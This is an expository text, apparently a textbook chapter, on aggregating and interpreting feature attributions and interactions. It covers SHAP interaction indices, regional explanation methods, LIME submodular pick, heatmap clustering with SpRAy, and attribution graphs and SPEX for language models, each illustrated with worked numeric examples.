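Interaction values can also be summarized by how often they exceed a threshold. In *Personalized survival probabilities for SARS-CoV-2 positive patients by explainable machine learning*, Zucco, Agius and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 33,938 people in eastern Denmark who had tested positive for the virus. The model uses 22 features to predict the probability of death in each of the following 12 weeks. For each pair of features, they calculated the percentage of deceased patients with an interaction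 value above 0.01 in absolute value.

Among patients who died within four weeks, age and the week of the prediction each interacted with several other features in at least 80% of cases. An interaction with the week means a feature's effect on risk changes over time. Among those who died after more than eight weeks, age, body mass index, the number of prescribed medicines and vitamin supplements interacted with each other in more than 70% of cases.

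These percentages measure how common an interaction is, not how strong it is, since values of 0.011 and 0.2 count equally. Missing data also make some percentages hard to interpret. Lymphocyte count interacted with the number of medicines in at least 60% of the later deaths, but only 1,135 people in the whole dataset had a recorded lymphocyte count. For many patients, the model may have been responding to the absence of the test.

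The H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, measures interactions for the whole dataset without explaining individual predictions. It uses partial dependence, the average output when one or two features have fixed values. For features 1 and 2,

H² = E[ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² ] / E[ PD₁₂² ]

where each partial dependence function is first shifted to average zero. The numerator measures what the two separate curves miss, and the denominator measures the joint effect of the pair. In the running example, H² is 4/6, so the interaction accounts for two thirds of the joint effect.

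A pair of features can have a high H-statistic and a small average interaction value, or the reverse. In the model 10·x3 + 0.01·x1·x2, features 1 and 2 have an H² of 1, the highest possible score for independent features, because their tiny joint effect is entirely an interaction. Their average off-diagonal entry is only 0.005. In the model x1 + x2 + x3 + 12·x1·x2·x3, the same pair has an H² of 0, because averaging over x3 removes the three-way term, but its average off-diagonal entry is 3. An analyst can therefore use the H-statistic to check whether a pair ranked highly by average interaction value interacts on its own or only in combination with other features.

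### Other ways to divide higher-order interactions

Several indices report effects for single features and pairs, but they treat larger interactions differently. Using the Shapley interaction index for both features and pairs would count some effects more than once. In the three-way example, it gives 4 to each feature and 6 to each pair, a total of 30 instead of 12. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the index does not satisfy efficiency, which is another name for local accuracy.

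SHAP interaction values adjust the diagonal to restore the correct total. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values extend this correction to larger groups of features. They use the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups included and adjust the values for all smaller groups.

The Shapley-Taylor index adds up correctly without producing false main effects. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines it by averaging over random orders of the features. When the index goes only up to pairs, each feature gets exactly its main effect, and each pair gets the average difference ∇, where S contains the features that come before both members of the pair. In the three-way example, feature 3 comes before both of the others in a third of the orders, so the pair gets 12/3 = 4. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one unit, so feature 3 comes before the pair in half of the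 orders and the pair gets 12/2 = 6.

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares this to a Taylor series, which approximates a function by adding simple terms. The effects of smaller groups are like the ordinary terms, and those of the largest reported groups are like the remainder, because they absorb all higher-order effects. The index is distinguished by a property called interaction distribution. *Technical Note* (2020) defines this to mean that a pure interaction among a set of features contributes nothing to smaller subsets of that set unless they are of the largest reported size.

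Faith-Shap gives up this property to get a closer approximation. It extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP by fitting v(S) with a formula that has a coefficient for every feature and every pair. In the three-way example, the best fit has a coefficient of −2 for each feature and 6 for each pair. When two features are known, the true expected output is 0. The formula gives −2 − 2 + 6 = 2, while the Shapley-Taylor values would give 4. The negative coefficients keep the pairs from adding too much and don't represent effects of individual features.

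The table compares the indices for 12·x1·x2·x3 and 12·x1·x2·x3·x4 when every feature equals 1. Pairs are the largest groups reported.

| Index | Three-way: each feature | Three-way: each pair | Four-way: each feature | Four-way: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| n-Shapley values | −2 | 6 | −3 | 4 |
| Faith-Shap | −2 | 6 | −2.4 | 3.6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

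The last three rows each add up to 12. Shapley-Taylor is best for reading main effects from the results, and Faith-Shap is best for approximating the model with a formula when some features are unknown. None of the three methods can show that the pairs' effects come from a larger interaction unless the analyst also computes values for groups of three or four features. In the three-way model, all three methods would then assign 12 to the group of three and 0 to everything else.

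Interaction values depend on the value function as well as the index. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that Shapley-Taylor values are zero for features the model ignores if unknown features are drawn independently of the known ones, but can be nonzero if the unknown features are drawn from conditional distributions.

### Cost and software

Tree SHAP can compute interaction values without considering every set of features. ∇ᵢⱼ is the difference between feature i's effect with j and without it, so the interaction value is half the difference between two SHAP values for feature i, one with j always known and one with j always unknown. Lundberg and colleagues therefore run Tree SHAP twice for each feature j. This takes O(TMLD²) time for T trees, M features, L leaves and depth D, compared with O(TLD²) for ordinary SHAP values.

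The mortality dataset requires 158 runs per person. Each person's matrix has 6,241 entries, so the matrices for all 14,407 people have about 90 million entries in total. The kidney dataset has 333 features and 10,745 visits, which gives about 1.2 billion entries. An analyst can save memory by adding each matrix to a running average and keeping the full results only for the pairs to be plotted.

Much of this work is unnecessary if the trees are shallow. In path-based Tree SHAP, two features that never appear on the same path from root to leaf have an interaction value of zero, so each leaf requires considering only the features on its path, at most D of them, instead of all M. In the kidney model, whose trees have a maximum depth of 5, this would reduce the number of features considered at each leaf from 333 to at most 5. *GPUTreeShap*, the graphics-processor version of Tree SHAP, also computes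 interaction values for pairs of features.

Larger groups quickly become too numerous to report. With 79 features there are 3,081 pairs, 79,079 groups of three and about 1.5 million groups of four. SHAP-IQ, which Fabian Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates interactions of any order by sampling sets of features and works with any model. KernelSHAP-IQ, from 2024, estimates them with weighted regression. TreeSHAP-IQ calculates interactions of any order exactly for tree models. The open-source package `shapiq` implements many of these methods and can draw the results as a network, with features as nodes and interactions as connecting lines.

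### Interactions in survival models

Interaction values also depend on which model output they explain. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki et al., 2026) studies this for models that predict when an event such as death will happen. These models can output a hazard (the rate of death at a given time among people still alive) or a survival probability (the chance of living beyond that time).

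The researchers prove that a model without interactions in the logarithm of the hazard has interactions in the hazard itself and in the survival probability. Suppose each of two favourable features halves the hazard, regardless of the other. If 37% of people with neither feature survive for five years, about 61% of those with one and 78% of those with both will survive. The first feature adds 24 percentage points and the second adds only 17, so the features interact in the survival probability.

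SurvSHAP-IQ calculates n-Shapley values at a series of times and plots each effect as a curve. In tests on ten simulated risk formulas, each with three independent features and 1,000 samples, the curves for the logarithm of the hazard matched the terms in the formula when only main effects changed over time. When an interaction changed over time, part of that change also appeared in the curve for one of its features, even though that feature's own term was constant. The hazard and survival curves showed interactions even when the formula had none, as the theory predicts.

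Langbein and colleagues also report that the effects added up to the predictions almost perfectly, with an average error below 0.015 for the trained models. This is a useful check on the software, but it is weak evidence that each interaction is correct, because the exact values have to add up to the prediction however they divide it among features and pairs. The comparison with known formulas is better evidence of that.

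Langbein and colleagues then applied the method to a model of survival with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. The model has 100 trees of depth 4 and nine features, and they explained its predictions for 77 patients. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. They suggest that the model treats the two measurements as partly redundant. However, the interaction is also negative in the example of two favourable features, even though each feature there halves the hazard independently of the other. Explaining the logarithm of the hazard as well would help to distinguish redundancy from independent effects.

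Exact calculation is practical for up to about 10 features. On four datasets with 10 to 16 features, regression gave the most accurate estimates of the methods the study compared. However, it needs more evaluations than there are interactions to estimate, and 16 features already have 120 pairs. On one dataset, regression was unstable with 64 evaluations. The study tested only pairwise interactions and at most 70 features.

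### Finding interactions from slopes

Another recent method looks for interactions by examining how the model's slope varies between samples. In the running example, if the features could take any value, the slope in x1 would be 1 + 2·x2. Samples with the same x1 can have different slopes only because of an interaction, and plotting the slope against x2 shows the form of that interaction.

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general procedure. It measures each sample's slope within short intervals of one feature, as in an accumulated local effects plot. Within each interval, it fits an additive model that predicts these slopes from the other features. If another feature's curve in this model is clearly not flat, that feature probably interacts with the first one. If the curve is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in the first feature. If only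 the curve's height changes, the interaction is a product of two separate curves.

The researchers tested this on three formulas with nine features, one of them with both independent and correlated features. They ran each of these four settings 30 times with 1,000 samples. Feature 1 interacted with five of the other eight features. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, the method found all five with very few false positives and classified their forms perfectly. It also correctly found no interaction between feature 1 and a feature that had a correlation of about 0.85 with it. Correlations and complicated higher-order interactions made the classification less reliable, especially for products.

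The additive models fitted the slopes almost perfectly, but this is not strong evidence. Each interval had only about 53 samples, and an additive model with eight curves, each built from seven basis functions, is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that these scores cannot detect overfitting. Their main results also come from applying the method to the true formulas. When they applied it to trained models, it often found interactions between feature 1 and every other feature in a support vector machine, and there was no way to check whether the model had learned them.

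One test applied the method to an XGBoost model of hourly electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. The model accounted for 92% of the variance in the test data. The method found that solar radiation interacted with all six other features, with approximate p-values below 10⁻⁹. These p-values are only a rough guide because they assume random errors, which a model's own outputs don't have. With thousands of samples, even a very weak interaction could also be statistically significant.

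The plots are more informative. They show that predicted consumption was higher than the separate effects would suggest when radiation and temperature were both low or both high. Heiß and colleagues attribute this to lighting and heating when both were low, and to cooling when both were high. They argue that earlier methods measure interactions without showing their form, or show only certain types. This is a little unfair to plots of SHAP interaction values, since the plot for age and sex shows how the gap between the sexes changes with age. But those plots don't test or classify the form of an interaction. When features are correlated, interventional SHAP can also evaluate the model on impossible combinations of values, which the slopes largely avoid.

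## Grouping explanations instead of averaging them

Suppose a model predicts how many customers a shop will have on a given day. Each degree above the usual temperature adds 3 customers at seaside shops and removes 3 at shops in shopping centres. If half of the shops are of each type, the average effect of a warmer day is zero and the partial dependence curve for temperature is flat, even though temperature matters at every shop. The mean absolute attribution is above zero, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether warmer days add or remove customers at either type of shop.

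Averaging can hide effects that run in opposite directions in different samples, a problem that Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) call aggregation bias in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. They trained a small neural network on 500 simulated samples in which the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of x1 when x3 is positive and falls by 3 otherwise. The network accounted for 94% of the variance in new data, but its partial dependence curve for x1 was almost horizontal. One way to avoid this problem is to group the samples or their explanations and then describe each group.

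### Clustering the rows of the attribution table

Clustering algorithms group samples that are close together, but with raw features, the distance between samples depends on the units. A difference of 10 years in age counts as much as 10 kilograms in weight, but recording weight in grams would make age almost irrelevant. Rescaling the features makes their ranges similar, but it doesn't show which ones matter for the outcome.

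In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues clustered the rows of the attribution table instead and called this supervised clustering. Attributions share one unit and are zero for features the model ignores, so neither those features nor the features' original units affect the distances between rows. Researchers have also clustered the heatmaps that explain image classifiers.

Lundberg and his colleagues tested the idea on 2,000 people from an American census dataset. An XGBoost model with 500 trees predicted the log-odds that each person earned at least $50,000 a year. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Their plot showed several distinct groups of people whose predictions were high or low for similar reasons.

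To measure the groups' quality, the team replaced each prediction with its group's average and calculated R², the share of the variance in the predictions that remained. R² is 1 when every sample has its own group and 0 when all samples are in one group. A good clustering keeps R² high for as long as possible as groups merge. SHAP values did better than Saabas's single-order attributions on the census data, and their advantage was clearer on an Alzheimer's dataset, where the model predicted cognitive scores from 200 measures of gene activity.

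R² is a questionable measure here because it is high whenever the predictions within each group are similar, even if the reasons for them differ. In the running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the samples (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have a prediction of −2, but their attributions are (0, −2) and (−2, 0). Grouping the four samples by prediction gives three groups and an R² of 1. Clustering them by attributions into three groups separates these two samples and merges one of them with (−1, −1), whose attributions are (0, 0). This lowers R² to 0.92, even though the method is meant to separate samples whose predictions have different reasons.

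### Subgroups in the mortality and kidney data

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues applied hierarchical clustering to the SHAP values of their mortality model. The main groups were young, middle-aged and older people. These contained smaller groups, including people with high blood pressure at an early age, young people with signs of inflammation, and underweight older people. Doctors already knew that all three have a high risk of death. According to the team, they would not have found these groups by clustering the raw features.

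The division by age is unsurprising, because age is the model's most important feature and so contributes most to the distances. The smaller groups are more interesting, but the researchers picked them out from a heat map, which doesn't show how sharply each group differs from its neighbours.

For the kidney data, the team applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the attributions, which finds the directions in which they vary most across visits. The main direction followed the attribution of blood creatinine, which doctors use to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The next followed the attribution of protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. When each visit was plotted along these two directions, predicted risk increased fairly smoothly from left to right. The same analysis of the raw features was much harder to interpret.

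PCA favours columns with a large variance, so the most important features tend to dominate its main directions. Unlike a ranking, the plot shows that the two measurements identify different patients as at risk. Lundberg and his co-authors conclude that doctors should measure both. Since both were already established predictors of kidney failure, the result is more useful as a check on the model than as medical evidence.

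But clustering rows doesn't solve the problem of the shops. Suppose both types of shop have the same distribution of temperatures, with the usual temperature as its mean. On a day one degree warmer than usual, a seaside shop's prediction is 3 customers above average, and SHAP attributes 1.5 to temperature and 1.5 to the type of shop. On a day one degree cooler than usual, a shop in a shopping centre gets the same attributions. Clustering would put these two rows together, even though warmer weather would raise the seaside shop's prediction and lower the other shop's.

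### Choosing a few explanations to read

Another approach is to read a few individual explanations. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed a way to choose them in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. To explain a text classifier's prediction, LIME removes random words from the document and records how the output changes. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The formula uses only a few words, and each word's coefficient is its attribution.

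The selection method, called submodular pick, scores each word j by

Iⱼ = √( Σ |Wᵢⱼ| )

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's weight in the explanation of document i and the sum runs over all documents. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total score of all the words that appear in at least one of them. The method starts with the explanation that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that increases coverage most. This is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage for the same number of explanations.

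Suppose there are four reviews and every weight is 1. The explanations of reviews 1 and 2 both contain "price" and "service", review 3's contains only "service", and review 4's contains only "delivery". The scores are 1.73 for "service", 1.41 for "price" and 1 for "delivery". The method first picks review 1, with a coverage of 3.15. Reviews 2 and 3 would now add nothing, so it picks review 4 next.

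The researchers tested this with two classifiers that decide whether a text is about Christianity or atheism. One relied on details such as email headers and the names of frequent posters. It was right for 94.0% of the test posts but only 57.3% of new web pages. The other, trained after the researchers removed many of these words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Groups of 100 people recruited online saw explanations of six documents and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. When the documents were chosen at random, 75% picked the better one, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). The share was higher when submodular pick selected the documents.

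In another experiment, people marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier, accuracy on the new web pages had improved. People who saw explanations chosen by submodular pick removed an average of 200 words and ended with better classifiers than people who saw randomly chosen explanations, who removed an average of 157.

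These experiments show that the method helps people find suspicious words. They are weaker evidence that the chosen explanations represent the whole model, because coverage ignores signs and counts each word only once. If "cheap" raises the output in some reviews and lowers it in others, one explanation is enough to cover it, so a reader could see only one of the two effects, as with the shops. The method also has to explain every document before it can choose any explanations. At 3 seconds each, about the time LIME took for a random forest with 1,000 trees, 10,000 explanations would take more than 8 hours.

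*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) also builds a global explanation from many local ones, using simple models that each approximate the original model in a small area.

### Adding up LIME weights

Submodular pick uses the score Iⱼ only to choose explanations, but one could also use it to rank words for the whole model. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) tested how well this works in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. They suspected that the score would favour common words. For example, "the" with a weight of 0.01 in 10,000 documents would score 10, while "puck" with a weight of 0.5 in 100 documents would score 7.1.

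They compared the score with two alternatives. Average importance is the mean of a word's absolute weights over the documents in which it has a nonzero weight, which gives 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "puck". Homogeneity-weighted importance reduces the original score for words whose weights are spread over many classes. For example, "puck" would keep most of its score if it mattered only for posts about hockey.

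To test a ranking, the researchers removed the highest-ranked words from each document and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They removed up to 20 words for a classifier of positive and negative sentences, and up to 50 for one that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics.

Removing words in order of LIME's score did only slightly better than removing random words, and the first few words removed had no more effect than random ones. Average importance and homogeneity weighting both did better, with average importance slightly ahead for the sentences and homogeneity weighting ahead for the newsgroup posts. The researchers suggest that averaging works less well with many classes because a word that matters for one topic can have small weights in posts about the others.

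The result also bears on the mean absolute attribution. Taking a square root doesn't change a ranking, so LIME's score orders the words exactly as their average absolute weight over all documents would. But the test only removes words that are present in the document, so it favours words with large effects wherever they appear. A ranking by total effect instead measures how much a word matters across the whole dataset.

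Any method that combines LIME weights also inherits their errors. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME can give different results from run to run and that its weights depend on how the analyst defines "close to the original".

### Splitting the input space into regions

Regional methods divide the possible inputs into groups and explain the model separately in each. *MeLIME* (2020) describes an early example, K-LIME, as clustering the dataset and fitting one linear model to each cluster. A related method, LIME-SUP, forms the groups with a decision tree. Each group then has a defining rule, such as "seaside shops", so anyone can tell where a new sample belongs.

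*GLEAMS* (2024) also splits the inputs into boxes and fits a linear model in each. The coefficients in a box are its local explanation. A feature's global importance is the average of the absolute values of its coefficients across the boxes, weighted by box. In the shop example, temperature would have coefficients of 3 and −3 in the two boxes and a global importance of 3. The global importance still has no sign, but the reader can find the sign in each box's coefficient.

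These methods approximate the model with straight lines. GADGET, introduced by Herbinger and colleagues, keeps the model's own curves and searches for regions where one curve per feature describes every sample well. It works with partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP dependence plots.

Consider how GADGET would use partial dependence to choose a split for four shops, one small and one large shop of each type, if size has no effect:

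1. Calculate each shop's ICE curve for temperature and subtract the curve's own average. At one degree below the usual temperature, the usual temperature and one degree above it, the seaside curves are −3, 0 and 3. The shopping-centre curves are 3, 0 and −3.
2. Average the curves in the region. The result is 0 at all three temperatures.
3. Add up the squared distances between the curves and their average. Each shop contributes 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, so the total is 72. Herbinger and her co-authors call this total the risk.
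4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on both sides of every possible split and add the two risks.
5. Choose the split with the lowest total, then look for further splits within each new region.

| Split | Risk on one side | Risk on the other side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72 |
| By size | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| By type | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GADGET therefore splits by type, and the two regional curves have slopes of 3 and −3. If the analyst is studying several features, step 4 sums their risks, so all the plots use the same regions. An earlier method, REPID, needed separate regions for each feature.

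Subtracting each curve's average is essential. Suppose large shops have 50 more customers than small ones at every temperature. Without the subtraction, the starting total would be 7,572, and a split by size would remove 7,500 of it even though size doesn't change the effect of temperature. Herbinger and colleagues prove that with the subtraction, the risk depends only on interactions between the feature of interest and other features. They also prove that enough splits will reduce the risk to zero if the algorithm can split on every feature involved in those interactions.

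The number of regions needed can be large. If the model is x1·x2 and x2 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, dividing the range of x2 into k equal parts leaves 1/k² of the risk for x1, so two regions remove 75% of it, but removing 99% takes ten. The algorithm also considers one split at a time, so it can miss interactions among three features. Suppose the effect of temperature at both types of shop were reversed in winter, and half the data came from winter. Splitting by type or season alone would leave the risk unchanged, so a rule that stops when no split helps would stop immediately.

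In a simulated example from Herbinger and colleagues, GADGET split on x3, the feature that reverses the effect of x1. They also drew separate curves for working days and other days in bicycle rental data. These curves show the interaction Hiabu and colleagues had found between working days and the hour of the day.

### Regions where explanation methods agree

Explanation methods can give conflicting results for the same model. On a warm day at a seaside shop, partial dependence gives temperature an effect of 0 and SHAP gives it 1.5, while the shop's own ICE curve rises by 3. If we explain only seaside shops and use only those shops as the background data, all three methods give 3.

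In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) show that many explanation methods disagree because they handle interactions differently. Their functional decomposition trees, or FD-Trees, split the inputs into regions where the model is approximately additive. On simulated and real datasets, this split reduced the disagreement between methods such as partial dependence and SHAP. Laberge and colleagues recommend publishing the tree with the explanations for each region.

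Dependence between features can also cause disagreement, because methods differ in how they fill in unknown values. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for regions that reduce the influence of both interactions and dependence. It fills in unknown values in each region using only data from that region. For example, if one region contained only people under 25, the method could no longer give a 20-year-old a much older person's 35 years of work experience.

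Agreement between the methods suggests that interactions are weak, but making the regions very small can also produce it. If a region contains a single sample that serves as its own background, every SHAP value is zero and the methods can hardly differ. An analyst should also report the number of regions and how many samples each contains.

### What the groups depend on

Clustering algorithms produce groups even when the data have none. Suppose a model uses one feature and its attributions are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best two clusters divide at 0, and the best three divide at −⅓ and ⅓. People with attributions of −0.1 and 0.1 are in different groups with two clusters but the same group with three. R² is 0.75 with two clusters and 0.89 with three, so a high R² isn't evidence of distinct groups. K-LIME chooses the number of clusters that maximizes R², which tends to favour more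 clusters when the analyst measures R² on the data used for fitting.

The groups also depend on how a model spreads an effect over its features. Suppose high blood pressure changes one attribution by 2, diabetes changes another by 1.7, and all four combinations of the two conditions are equally common. The best division into two clusters is by blood pressure. Now suppose another model makes the same predictions but averages two identical blood pressure readings. The difference of 2 is split into a difference of 1 in each of two columns, which gives a distance of about 1.41. The best division is now by diabetes, because 1.7 is larger than 1.41.

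Even a stable cluster shows only that the model treats its members similarly; they need not share a disease or a cause. For example, if one hospital ward rarely orders a certain blood test, its patients could form a cluster because the model responds to the missing value. Before calling a cluster a type of patient, researchers could check whether it reappears in data from another hospital and whether its members differ from other patients in something the model never used, such as their response to treatment.

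## Aggregation in image and language models

Averaging a column of attributions makes sense only if the column refers to the same thing in every sample. The age column of the mortality table refers to age for all 14,407 people, but a pixel position in a photograph or a word position in a text usually has no such fixed meaning. Pixel 500 might show a horse's ear in one photograph and grass in another, and the fifth word might be "awful" in one review and "the" in the next.

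Averaging attributions by pixel position mostly shows where objects tend to appear. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that recognises ships. Heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its attribution, showed that the wheelhouse mattered most for some ships and the sails or the bow for others. The average heatmap highlights the centre of the image, presumably because photographers tend to put ships there.

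Aggregation is difficult when features don't line up across inputs, but some images avoid this problem. If passport photographs always have the eyes in the same place, their pixel columns are nearly aligned. With text, one can give each word in the vocabulary its own column, as in the rankings built from LIME weights, but this helps only if the word plays a similar role everywhere. For example, "fails" is a complaint in "the plot fails" but part of a compliment in "her acting never fails to impress".

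### Clustering whole heatmaps

Lapuschkin and his co-authors clustered heatmaps instead of averaging them, much as other researchers cluster the rows of an attribution table. They computed the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and works back to the pixels. At each step, it divides a neuron's share of the output among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' attributions therefore add up to the output.

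Their clustering method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Link similar heatmaps into a network, and calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. If the network consists of four separate pieces, for example, exactly four eigenvalues are zero, so a gap after the fourth suggests four clusters.
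5. Examine the heatmaps in each cluster.

The team applied this to a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, trained on a public dataset of 9,963 photographs. The horse pictures formed four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the remaining two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. One of these two clusters contained upright pictures and the other wide ones.

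Experiments confirmed the result. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained for the same task.

The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so finding it again was an easy test for SpRAy. Its second discovery is more impressive, because nobody had noticed the problem when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square images, so the software padded the borders. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

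SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, which is probably why the tag produced two clusters. Resizing portrait and landscape pictures to the same shape distorts the tag differently in each. The tag and the padding were easy to find partly because they stayed near the edges. A misleading cue that appeared in a different place in each picture, such as a logo on riders' clothing, might not form a cluster.

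### Units that every input shares

Another solution is to attribute the output to objects, which can be identified even when they move. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for a network that plays the video game Breakout. They divided the average attribution of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, by the average for the whole screen. Across six training runs, the paddle became more important as the network learned to aim the ball. Later, the corners of the playing field became more important as the network learned to dig tunnels there.

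Most photographs and texts don't come with labelled objects, so researchers often use the network's internal parts instead. A neuron is the same unit for every input, so its column is well defined. But it can respond to several unrelated things, so the column may not have a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders are small networks meant to solve this problem. They learn to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.

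A simple attribution for such a feature is

aⱼ = zⱼ × ∂y/∂zⱼ

where zⱼ is the feature's activity and y is the output being explained. An analyst can average aⱼ over thousands of prompts, the texts given to a language model, wherever in each text the feature was active. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the interpreter has learned these features, so the result depends on the training of the autoencoder as well as the model.

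*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses attributions in this way to study grammar. Each example pairs two incomplete sentences, such as "The key" and "The keys", that need different verb forms. For each of four tasks, the researchers ranked internal units by attribution on 300 pairs and kept the top k as a circuit, the part of the network thought to do the task. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. This design is sound because the units were chosen and tested on different examples. A good circuit should be faithful, meaning it does the task without the rest of the network, and complete, meaning the rest can't do the task without it. The researchers argue that small circuits of ordinary neurons can be enough, without learned features.

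### What an average over prompts can hide

According to *ADAG* (2026), studies of several language models found similar two-step circuits for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In these circuits, features for the state become active before features for its capital.

Suppose a dataset has one such question for each of the 50 states. A feature for naming capitals has an attribution of 1 on every prompt. Each state's feature has an attribution of 1 on its own prompt and 0 on the others, so its average is 0.02. A minor punctuation feature with an attribution of 0.05 on every prompt would rank above all 50 state features, and the ranking would hide the intermediate step. As with the yes-or-no columns of a categorical feature, adding up the state features' attributions for each prompt before averaging gives them a combined score of 1.

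Averages also don't show whether a model relies on two features on different prompts or on both together. Suppose that in one model, feature A contributes the whole answer on half the prompts and feature B contributes it on the rest. In a second model, each feature contributes half the answer on every prompt. Both features average ½ in both models, but disabling A would destroy the first model's answers on half the prompts and weaken the second model's answers on all of them.

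Recent work therefore often starts with an attribution graph, which maps how a model processes one prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how researchers replace parts of the network with learned features and freeze its attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. The influence of one feature on another is then linear for that prompt. The features become the graph's nodes, and their influences on each other and on the output become its links.

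To compare graphs, researchers group related features into "supernodes", such as one for the state. This used to require a person. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives a language model descriptions of the features and asks it to group them. In 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, the groups included one for the intermediate step. This is good evidence that the grouping works, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the group. The paper also annotates 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and has a language model flag interesting ones for people to read. Like submodular pick, this helps to choose explanations, but it doesn't measure how common each route is.

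ADAG goes further towards a global description by tracing a whole dataset of questions about capitals and clustering features with similar attribution profiles into 64 groups. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) looks for features connected with a single fact by phrasing it in m different ways. For each phrasing, it adds up a feature's scores over all word positions and divides by the median score. It then combines the results Φ(p) with a power mean:

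( (1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ )^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to ½ favours features that recur across phrasings, and setting it to 2 favours features that are very important for one phrasing. The table shows two features with the same ordinary average.

| Scores on four phrasings | Ordinary average | ρ = ½ | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

Reporting both scores shows whether a feature is common or specialised. But the method discards any feature that moves in different directions for different phrasings, so it could discard features that take part in different routes.

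Careful averaging can't correct attributions that are misleading on each prompt. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that attributions based on slopes are local, and gives attention as an example. Suppose attention is split between two words whose scores differ by 6.9, so the first word's share is 99.9%. The slope is then almost zero, and multiplying it by the difference in scores gives an attribution of only 0.007. Yet removing the difference would cut that share to 50%. If this happens on most prompts, the average attribution will also be far too small.

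### Interactions among hundreds of words

Single-word attributions are often insufficient, as the phrase "never fails" shows. But a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of two to five words, far too many to test separately. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important groups without listing them all.

SPEX masks different sets of words and records the model's output, such as the score for a positive review. Let xᵢ be +1 if word i is present and −1 if it is masked. Over random masks, the functional decomposition of the output is known as its Fourier transform and has terms such as 3·x₁ or −2·x₁·x₄·x₇. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves few words.

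The running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 is already in this form, so we can use it to show how the search works. Suppose we always mask words 1 and 2 together, so both variables equal s. The output becomes 2 + 2s. To find which term produced the constant 2, we repeat the runs with word 1's mask reversed. The constant changes to −2, so the term must contain word 1. Reversing only word 2's mask has the same effect, and reversing any other word's mask has no effect, so the term is 2·x1·x2. Reversing either word's mask also changes the coefficient of s from 2 to 0, so that coefficient must combine several terms, which a different set of masks can separate.

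SPEX reverses many words at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code used in digital communications. For a text of 900 words it needs only 50 rounds, compared with 900 if words were reversed one at a time. Small terms act like noise and can make a large term's sign look wrong in some rounds. With the settings in the paper, the basic decoder is guaranteed to identify a term if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The algorithm then subtracts the terms it has found and searches again.

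SPEX uses three sets of 256 masks, each in its original form and with 50 reversals. This takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs of the model to explain one 900-word text. Explaining 1,000 such texts would take about 39 million runs.

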